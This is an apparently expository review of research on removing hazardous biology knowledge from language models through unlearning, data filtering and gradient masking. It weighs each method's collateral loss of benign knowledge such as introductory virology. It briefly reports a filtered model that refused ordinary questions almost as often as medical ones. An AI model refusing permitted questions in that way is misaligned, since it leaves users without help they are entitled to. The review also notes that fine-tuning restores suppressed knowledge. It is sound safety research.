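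Different models also had trouble with different concepts. Automation was among the three concepts that a small Qwen model separated best with three of the four methods, but among the three that Llama separated worst with all four. A developer who finds that a method spares adjacent knowledge in one model therefore can't assume it will in another.

Kale and Harris left out concepts with hardly any benign use, including explicit bioterrorism, so their results apply to virology only by analogy. The separation scores may also be too high. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so a model could learn to distinguish them partly by style, whereas real questions from a student and an attacker might be worded alike.

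### How far newer methods narrow the loss

Ling and colleagues attribute RMU's failures on harmless questions to where it sends the activations. The random point is far from the activations that ordinary text produces, so the later layers have never learned to handle it sensibly. Ling and colleagues' own method, retain-anchored attraction (RA²), moves the activations for hazardous text to a more familiar region.

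It begins by running Wikipedia text through the model and collecting the activations at one layer. From these it selects 5,000 that are spread widely apart, called anchors. For each token of hazardous text in Zephyr, it finds the three nearest anchors $q_1, q_2, q_3$ and reduces

$$L_{\text{attract}} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} a_j\,\bigl(1-\cos(h_{\text{new}}(t),\,q_j)\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so this quantity shrinks as the token's activations turn towards the anchors. The weights $a_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for nearer anchors. A retain term like RMU's limits changes to the activations for ordinary text at the next layer. The model should then process a hazardous word much like a nearby ordinary word.

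Ling and colleagues compared RA² with RMU and with RMU-LAT, a variant that adds adversarial training to make the forgetting more persistent. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| % correct | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, untouched | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| with RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| with RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 24.5 |
| with RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
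| Qwen3-8B, untouched | 76.2 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| with RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 |
| with RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 46.9 |
| with RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

In Zephyr, RA² recovered 12.7 of the 26.4 points that the RMU model had lost after a WMDP question, or just under half. In Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, it recovered 6.1 of 28.5. RMU also lowered Qwen's ordinary MMLU score by more than 15 points, so the one-point drop that Li and colleagues found in Zephyr does not hold for every model. RA² reduced Qwen's drop to about 6 points.

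RA²'s advantage over RMU was smaller when Zephyr had to write out its answers after a WMDP question. Scored by overlap with the correct answer, the original model got 27.9, RA² 21.0 and RMU 18.1. Ling and colleagues also checked whether RA² spared harmless questions only because it failed to suppress hazardous ones in mixed prompts, and found that it still suppressed them. With a harmless question in front, Zephyr with RA² scored 29.6% on WMDP biology, almost the same as without one.

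To test their explanation, they reversed the direction of the push, so that hazardous text moved away from the anchors, and changed nothing else. Unlearning was just as strong, with a score of 29.5% on WMDP biology, and the MMLU score was if anything higher, at 57.1%. But the model's score after a WMDP question fell to 24.0%, which is no better than guessing. This is good evidence that much of the damage in mixed prompts is avoidable, since two versions of one method produced the same forgetting with very different side effects. It also shows that MMLU averages can mislead, because they would have ranked the worse version higher.

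RA² is sensitive to its settings, though. Turning the target direction by 30 degrees lowered the score on the mixed questions by about 10 points, and changing the strength of the push had an even larger effect.

| Strength of the push | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| 0.0067 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 53.9 |
| 0.0100 | 31.9 | 56.8 | 44.6 |
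| 0.0133 | 29.5 | 56.1 | 32.6 |

Between the last two rows, the model's WMDP biology score fell another 2.4 points, while its score on harmless questions in a hazardous context fell 12 points. A developer who insisted on the lowest possible WMDP score would lose most of the method's gains.

Later methods do not always do less damage. Ling and colleagues also tested KUDA, a 2026 method that changes activations, as RMU does. After KUDA, Zephyr still scored 55.3% on MMLU, but it scored below 23% both on questions with a hazardous wrong answer and on questions that followed a WMDP item. RMU-LAT showed a similar pattern in Zephyr, with a higher MMLU average than RMU but worse results on all three tests of harmless questions near the hazard. Trying to make the forgetting persist therefore seems to have increased the damage to performance on those questions.

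Combining NPO with the anchors gave the best result. With the settings Ling and colleagues chose, NPO alone left Zephyr with 54.2% on MMLU and 45.3% after a WMDP question, already better than RA² on these mixed questions. Adding the anchors raised the scores to 57.3% and 49.1%, while the average over WMDP biology and cybersecurity stayed just under 30%. The remaining loss on mixed questions was about 7 points, compared with 26 for RMU.

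None of this shows that knowledge of introductory virology survives unlearning. Ling and colleagues report MMLU as a single average, of which virology is a very small part, and most of the questions in their mixed prompts come from other fields. Their tests measure whether a hazardous context stops a model from using knowledge that has little to do with the hazard. The student's question about how a virus spreads is harder because its subject is nearly the same as the hazard. A method that makes the model treat virus-related words as ordinary ones might damage the answer less noticeably than RMU does.

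All the models in these experiments are also small by current standards. Ling and colleagues tested no model above eight billion weights, and expect that larger ones may need more anchors. The only hint about the effect of size comes from Kale and Harris, who applied RMU to Qwen models of 3, 7 and 32 billion weights and found separation scores of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.53. Larger models may keep harmful and harmless uses further apart to begin with, which would fit the finding that stored facts overlap less in them. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and Yi-34B's virology score fell nearly to the level of guessing, as Zephyr's did.

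## What is lost when the knowledge is left out of training

Data filtering removes hazardous text before training, so the developer doesn't have to separate hazardous from benign knowledge in the model's weights. The developer has to separate them in the text instead, which is difficult when both appear on the same page. For example, a web page on how a respiratory virus spreads may also describe laboratory work that the developer wants to keep out. Discarding the page also removes the explanation of transmission that a public-health student needs.

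### Catching hazardous text and sparing the rest

A filter is a classifier. It gives each document a score for how likely it is to be hazardous, and the developer discards everything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold lets less hazardous text through but discards more harmless text. Two fractions describe the result:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents discarded}}{\text{all documents discarded}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents discarded}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}.$$

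In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of keywords. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. Some are fairly ordinary, such as "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and a page of a student textbook could easily contain two.

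On a set of labelled documents, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. For every 1,000 hazardous documents in the set, it caught about 982, along with about 1,250 harmless ones, so more than half of what the filter would discard is benign. The accuracy that O'Brien and colleagues report implies that the set had about 1,800 harmless documents for every 1,000 hazardous ones. The list therefore caught roughly 69% of the harmless documents, many of which were papers on general biology.

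Precision also depends on how common hazardous documents are, and they are much rarer on the web than in this test set. The keyword list discarded 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training corpus. For its precision to be 44% on that corpus too, nearly 4% of the documents would have to deal with hazardous biology, which is hard to believe. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding a second classifier that discarded only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, and the discarded share fell to 0.94%. If that share is about right, only one in nine of the documents that the keyword list discarded dealt with hazardous biology. This estimate is rough because they didn't label a sample of the real corpus, but they agree that their filters probably discarded a lot of harmless text.

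The paper includes a few of the discarded documents, all from the final phase of training and all flagged by both the keyword list and the classifier. Three were medical texts: a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. The filter also discarded a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. A model doesn't need the basketball article, but the medical texts contain the adjacent knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

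A better keyword list would probably not solve this. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign knowledge in dual-use fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keyword rules can't separate them.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and exercises. A keyword list flagged documents for removal, and a second classifier, a small language model, could restore them. The researchers set the classifier to discard a flagged document for even an estimated 1% chance of being hazardous. In the final phase, the keyword list alone discarded 9.36% of documents, and the two stages together discarded 4.96%.

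The researchers replaced the discarded text, so every model trained on the same amount of data. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the content of that data.

| Filtering (scores in % correct) | WMDP biology, harder to guess | WMDP biology, options not shown | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Keywords only, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
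| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

The first column of scores uses only the 868 questions in the more robust version of the test. There, filtering removed 42% to 50% of the points scored above guessing. For the second column, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to each answer, without showing it the four options together. By that measure, the filtered models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

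Having fewer biology exams in its training data doesn't explain a filtered model's low score. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions. Each gained about two points on WMDP biology, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The overall MMLU score fell by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Changes this small could be chance, because the unfiltered model's MMLU score differs by 0.8 points between two of the paper's tables. One filtered model also scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one on a reading test unrelated to biology.

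O'Brien and colleagues also scored high-school and college biology separately from 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and medical genetics. They present these results in a bar chart without giving the numbers, and describe the effect on general abilities as minor. Their headline claim that they observed no degradation in "unrelated capabilities" doesn't cover virology, which they left out of both groups because it overlaps with the target. A filter that discards pages about coronaviruses and vaccines could seriously damage a model's knowledge of virology while barely changing its overall MMLU score.

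The filter discarded a lot of harmless text but had only a small effect on the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. In their own summary, O'Brien and colleagues say that this surprised them, and that they now think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. The effect was probably small because general biology is repeated so often. Many thousands of documents explain how a cell works, so a model can lose some of them and still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise scientific facts because a model learns these from a small part of its training text. By the same reasoning, the worst collateral loss should be in benign knowledge that is both specialised and close to the target, such as research on hepatitis, which school and college exams don't cover.

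One of their failed experiments suggests that the filtered models may also have lost some general familiarity with biological text, which would explain part of the drop in WMDP scores after filtering. The researchers added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training text, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. In one version, a language model had filled the documents with misplaced terms from high-school cell biology. On several tests, the false documents raised the scores on hazardous questions instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that reading biological language, even nonsense, helped the models guess.

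### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the questions, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the relevant abstract.

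The filtered models lacked facts but could still follow technical biology, an ability that may be hard to separate from reading the subject well. This is a weakness if the aim is to stop misuse, but it limits the collateral loss. A doctor could paste in a paper on a virus and get help with it. With RMU, by contrast, a paragraph of hazardous material often disrupted the model's answers to whatever came next.

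O'Brien and colleagues found a similar disruption with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. Models trained this way did poorly even when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer.

The effects of filtering also held up better under further training than those of circuit breaking. Training on Wikipedia articles that weren't selected for hazardous biology quickly restored the hazardous knowledge of the models with circuit breaking, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Training on about 300 million tokens from the forget set itself raised the filtered models' scores, though they remained below the unfiltered model's. These results are consistent with circuit breaking suppressing knowledge that the filtered models never learned.

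### Discarding words instead of documents

If only a few sentences in a document are hazardous, discarding the whole document also loses the benign text, but keeping it leaves the hazardous sentences in the training data. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrase in English web pages.

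Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They tested two methods. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so they never appear in the input.

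Deciding which tokens are medical requires context, since "virus" can mean a disease or malicious software. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text automatically, using an interpretability tool that identifies medical concepts in another model's activations. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

In their measurements, a document filter classified 18% of the corpus as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Only 23% of all documents were free of medical tokens. Filtering whole documents therefore means either discarding a lot of harmless text or letting a lot of medical text through.

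To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at many thresholds, discarding between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text. This is good evidence that some of the collateral damage from document filtering is avoidable.

On multiple-choice exams, the largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions and slightly below the unfiltered model on biology. Their scores on other subjects didn't change. The document-filtered model did about as well as the token-filtered models on the benign subjects but kept more of its medical knowledge.

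The loss of medical knowledge was obvious in the models' written answers. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one token-filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model's answer at least mentioned contaminated food. The experiment was meant to remove medical knowledge, but these answers suggest what users would get if a filter removed introductory virology as thoroughly.

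### The 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns

Rathi and Radford summarise the forgetting as a slowdown in learning. They take a filtered model and measure its loss on medical text. They then work out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the ratio

$$S = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}},$$

where $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computation they spent on the filtered model and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the amount the unfiltered one would need. For their largest models, $S$ was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. After token removal, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

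The ratios are so large partly because model loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Suppose the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$. A 7,000-fold slowdown then means a loss 56% higher than that of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation, and a 30-fold slowdown means a loss 19% higher. These two increases still differ by a factor of about three, but that is far less than the factor of more than 200 between the slowdowns.

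The two numbers also do not measure how much biology knowledge was lost. Rathi and Radford calculated each at the single threshold where the classifier best balanced precision and recall, and the two filters removed different amounts of medical content. The comparison across many thresholds is the better guide to collateral loss.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. In a separate test, the largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as an RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

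### Where medicine ended and biology began

Rathi and Radford counted virology as medicine, along with immunology and human physiology, and included MMLU virology in the exam the filtered models were supposed to fail. They didn't count public health or epidemiology as medicine. The student's question about how a virus spreads therefore belongs to a field they meant to keep, but it depends on virology, which they removed. They didn't test public health separately.

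Their biology test was also somewhat easier to pass than it sounds. It used research papers from bioRxiv, an online archive for biology, with medical documents and then individual medical tokens removed. The test is a clean measure of biology as they defined it, but it leaves out the passages that mix biology and medicine, where the student would be most likely to notice a loss.

Filtering also affected later training. Rathi and Radford trained their finished models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while the token-filtered model learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model. However, small token-filtered models were much worse at telling infectious disease from neurology. A developer may therefore find it much easier to make such a model refuse a whole field than to make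 it refuse only the dangerous part. Rathi and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

### Anthropic's experiment

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out a broader target, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

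Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's margin over random guessing. At the chosen threshold, scores did not drop significantly on MMLU as a whole, on its chemistry and biology questions, or on tests of prose, code and mathematics. More aggressive filtering lowered chemistry and biology scores the most, as would be expected if the damage falls mainly on the harmless subjects closest to the target.

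The lack of damage at the chosen threshold is not very impressive, because the filter also removed fairly little hazardous knowledge. Two-thirds of the above-chance score survived, and that score was already low. A filter that removes nothing does no damage, and this result is not very far from that point. Chen and colleagues also used the same benign tests to compare filters, which may make the chosen one look slightly better than it is.

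Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that a classifier's test score poorly predicted its value as a filter. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude to write some. The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. Filtering with this extra check slightly raised the score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the keyword list's 44% precision, which also comes from a test set that doesn't resemble the web.

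### How close the benign tests came to the target

| Experiment | Size of the largest model | What the filter targeted | Nearest benign test | Result on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Dual-use biology | High-school and college biology | Minor change |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine, including virology | Biology exams, and biology papers without medical words | Slight loss |
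| Chen and colleagues | Not disclosed | Weapons-related science | Chemistry and biology exams | No significant drop |

Three teams used different filters and found little or no loss in general biology, which is fairly good evidence that filtering spares it. But none of these experiments reports a score for introductory virology as knowledge to preserve, so they don't show whether filtering does less damage than RMU to the subject RMU damaged most. Other researchers could measure this with the models O'Brien and colleagues have released, although errors in MMLU's virology questions would limit what that test could show.

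The slight loss in Rathi and Radford's experiment is probably the most informative of the three results, because their filter removed nearly all the medical knowledge the exams could detect and the benign subject they tested borders directly on medicine. Chen and colleagues removed much less. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrower body of knowledge and tested school and college biology, which is some distance from what they removed.

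Model size makes all three results harder to apply to current systems. Larger models learn more from the same text, which could reduce the loss of benign knowledge. When Rathi and Radford filtered very aggressively, their larger models still learned much of the benign material from the remaining text, though every model did somewhat worse than with lighter filtering. But a larger model may also learn more from the hazardous text that a filter misses. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs.

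A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong by the lead researcher of *Deep Ignorance*, argues that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart, because one that really understood chemistry and biology would work it out. Experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* can't settle this. Those models were weak even for their size, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology.

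If filtering proves too weak, a developer may combine it with another method, which could bring back some of the damage to benign knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that actively worsened the model's predictions on medical text. In models with a billion weights, undoing this took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. Stronger suppression also raised the model's loss on the text they wanted to keep, although this trade-off improved in larger models.

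### What developers have disclosed

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Outsiders know little about how much benign expertise is lost as a result. O'Brien and colleagues cited statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had judged the results. Even a full set of exam scores wouldn't show how filtering had affected a model's knowledge of virology without a matching unfiltered model for comparison.

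O'Brien has since noted that Anthropic's results broadly agree with those of *Deep Ignorance*, but that both are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. According to a reply in the same thread, the Chinese developer Moonshot says it filtered the training data of one of its Kimi models, apparently to limit the model's hacking ability, and the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks are "pretty weak". This account is second-hand and concerns hacking, so it doesn't show how much damage filtering does in biology.

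Developers of specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have been more specific about what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for these models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

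Sorting is easier here because a genome normally comes with a label identifying the virus. But a rule that excludes every virus infecting animals or plants also excludes those that matter to vaccine researchers and crop scientists. Such a filter can identify viral genomes with nearly perfect precision and still discard a great deal of harmless virology. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well it would have done without the filter, so how much the filter hurt its performance is also unknown.

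## Training a model so that the knowledge can be separated

Some researchers have tried keeping hazardous text in the training data while controlling which weights it can change. If the hazardous knowledge ends up in one known part of the network, a developer can switch that part off after training, and the rest of the model should still be able to answer a public-health student's questions.

### Reserving part of the network

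During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's prediction loss. Together these values form the gradient, which the program uses to adjust the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked some of these adjustments depending on the text. In its simplest form, a text $x$ changes the weight $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i},$$

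where $L(x)$ is the prediction loss on that text and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. Ordinary training is the case in which every mask is 1.

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. In their Wikipedia experiment, they treated three groups of text differently:

| Text | Reserved part while the model reads it | Weights the text can change |
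|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | On | Reserved part only |
| A random tenth of the other articles | Off | Everything except the reserved part |
| The remaining articles | On | All |

The second group trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. This part included only one of the 32 attention heads (components that pass information between words) in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved part's weights to zero.

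Suppose the two-input network used earlier to illustrate overlap also has a third weight, used only for the hazardous fact. Training on the harmless fact, $(0.6, 0.8)$, moves the two ordinary weights from zero to $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives the correct answer, 1. These weights also give 0.6 for the hazardous fact, $(1, 0)$, so the third weight supplies the remaining 0.4. Switching it off lowers the hazardous answer from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the harmless answer at 1. Because the two facts still overlap, some hazardous knowledge remains, but the harmless knowledge is no longer damaged.

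Knowledge separates less cleanly in a language model because most of the training text can change every weight. The method of masking also matters. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the activations, which also disturbs the learning signal for earlier layers. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia this way, its final losses were roughly the same as those of a model trained on filtered data a fifth of the way through training.

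### Absorption

The main argument for gradient routing is that it still works when some hazardous text is unlabelled. If a developer could label all of it correctly, filtering would be simpler. Cloud and colleagues found that what a model learns from unlabelled text on the target subject also tends to end up in the reserved part, which they called absorption. They suggest that the labelled text first builds units there that are useful for the whole subject. Those units then help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error to correct, so training is less likely to build the same ability elsewhere.

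In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights and restricted where in the model it could learn to predict the word "California". When that was the next word, the learning signal could pass through only one number in the activations of the chosen layers. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had restricted only "California".

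Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they switched off the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The proportion that leaked into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights. Spanish is also easy to separate because it shares few words with English, whereas hazardous virology shares most of its vocabulary with introductory virology.

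Absorption could also harm the student. An unlabelled page that explains how a virus spreads resembles the labelled material, so some of what the model learns from it may settle in the reserved part and be lost when that part is switched off. In an early test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and routed twenty words related to virology, including "virus", "vaccine", "cell" and "DNA". Switching off the reserved part raised the loss on ordinary educational web pages by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on papers from the WMDP forget set. After brief retraining on web pages and then on two of the papers, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on the papers and 0.03 above it on the web pages. The lasting damage was therefore mostly to the target, but they didn't test harmless biology separately.

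### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment did test subjects adjacent to the target, biology. Shilov and colleagues assigned each article one topic using Wikipedia's own classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. The adjacent subjects were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, and the general subjects were culture, geography, history and society.

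They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter discarded only the biology articles, and the strict filter also discarded those on adjacent subjects. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so their training included more of the remaining text.

Like Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into the computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. They reported the result as a compute penalty,

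$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{actual}}},$$

so a penalty of 38% means that the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 62% of the computation. A negative penalty means that it did better than an ordinary model.

| Compute penalty | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Adjacent subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
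| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, with a loss of 5% on general subjects (the same paper also gives 6%). The loss on adjacent subjects was much larger, though still smaller than with the strict filter.

The weak filter left every medical and chemical article in place, and nobody altered the model after training, so the 7% effect on adjacent subjects came from losing the medicine and chemistry that biology articles also teach. The true effect is probably larger, since the extra training on the remaining articles would have offset part of it. Shilov and colleagues also expect a perfect filter to do more damage, because it would remove the biology that theirs missed.

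Masking had the same handicap, since biology articles could change only weights that the researchers later removed, but that doesn't explain why its penalty was 38% instead of 7%. Absorption is a likely cause, because medical articles contain a lot of biology, and the model may have learned that biology in the reserved weights. If so, part of the penalty comes from losing biology that the researchers meant to remove. Losing medical knowledge may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

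Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking has the best trade-off, because its biology loss was higher than either filter's at any given loss on adjacent subjects. But their curves follow each model through training, so this compares the finished masked model with a partly trained, weakly filtered one. A developer would use the fully trained weakly filtered model, which retained considerably more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the masked model and only a little more of biology. Masking is the better choice if that extra biology is dangerous, but the weak filter is better for the student.

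The removal was at least durable. The masked model needed as much retraining on biology as the strictly filtered one to return to an ordinary biology loss, and far more than the model unlearned with RMU did. But at first the masked model's loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that masking had hidden some of the knowledge only superficially.

### Keeping what other articles also teach

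Reserving one part of the network for a whole subject treats everything in the biology articles alike, although many of their facts also appear elsewhere. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead gave each article its own set of units. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared units that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article switched on a fixed, randomly chosen 100 from the pool, so two articles had only one or two of these in common on average.

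The facts separate during training, without labels for where each one belongs. The shared units learn from every article, so training on other articles keeps disturbing what they have learned about a fact that appears only once. Each article's own units are disturbed much less, so they learn such a fact first. A fact that many articles repeat is reinforced in the shared units and stays there.

When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's units, the model lost most facts found only in that article but kept those found in other articles too. It also kept some facts it could infer from related material. A model retrained without the article showed the same pattern. By contrast, unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the unique ones.

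This helps the student, because many texts explain how viruses spread. But removing a whole field means switching off thousands of related articles at once, which would presumably also remove facts that only those articles share. The closest test covered the seven Harry Potter books, and Ghosal and colleagues did not report what happened to knowledge of similar fiction. Repetition also protects hazardous facts if they appear in a source that nobody marked for removal. And the developer has to choose the sources before training, because the method cannot handle a later request that cuts across them.

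### Six models with different amounts of overlap

All these experiments are based on the assumption that separating two subjects in a network makes one easier to remove without harming the other. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They varied the model while keeping the texts and the unlearning method the same. Earlier researchers had varied the texts or the method, which left other explanations open.

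They trained six models of 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia articles. One had ordinary training throughout. The other five used selective gradient masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. This time they left the reserved part switched on, because they wanted masking to change only how much biology overlapped with everything else.

To check the separation, they compared each model's final activations for articles on different subjects. By all three measures, biology became more separate as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Biology moved away from the adjacent subjects only about two-thirds as much as from the rest of Wikipedia.

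They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to every model, using several settings and five repetitions of each. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes the model worse at predicting biology text, mainly where it was most confident, while continuing to train it on other text. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains the model on the other text while pushing all its weights away from their original values.

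Wybitul and colleagues compared the damage when the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower in the most separated models | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping margins of error | Lower, with overlapping margins of error |
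| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

The WGA result is the most convincing. The model with ordinary training suffered the most damage at every level of forgetting, and the models with at least 60% masking did clearly better as a group. WDR may have benefited less because its formula doesn't use the biology text, so nothing directs the damage towards biology.

The fourfold improvement with RMU is small in absolute terms, because RMU did very little measurable damage to unrelated subjects in any of the models, around a hundredth of what WDR did. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU's effect on adjacent subjects may also have been too small to reveal a pattern, so the unclear result doesn't show that separation doesn't help. None of the methods used adjacent articles during unlearning, so this is a fair test of damage to knowledge that nobody tried to protect.

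Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than the overlap. It may also have changed how much biology the models knew. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained with masking throughout had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, even with the reserved part switched on. The most separated models in the later experiment probably also knew less biology before unlearning, and raising a weak model's loss by 0.4 may not be equivalent to raising a strong model's loss by the same amount. Masking also gathers the biology into a small set of weights, which might make it easier to remove regardless of how much it overlaps with other subjects. The experiment is strong evidence that training can make later unlearning less damaging, and somewhat weaker evidence that reduced overlap is the reason.

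### Whether it helps to know where the knowledge is

Where a model stores knowledge and how much that knowledge overlaps with other subjects are separate questions. Many researchers have tried to find the weights that hold a fact and change only those. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues (2025), among others, which found that when unlearning succeeded, targeting the weights identified this way was not the reason.

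One explanation is that the techniques pick the wrong weights. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that most affect a model's answer from those that look up the fact. Changing the components that most affect the answer might leave the model able to recall the fact when asked a different question. But in an ordinary model nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored, so researchers can't tell whether a technique has picked the right weights.

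Boglioni and colleagues built models in which they knew which weights stored the facts about each group of people. They taught models with one billion and seven billion weights the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The aim was to remove the facts about three groups and keep those about the other three.

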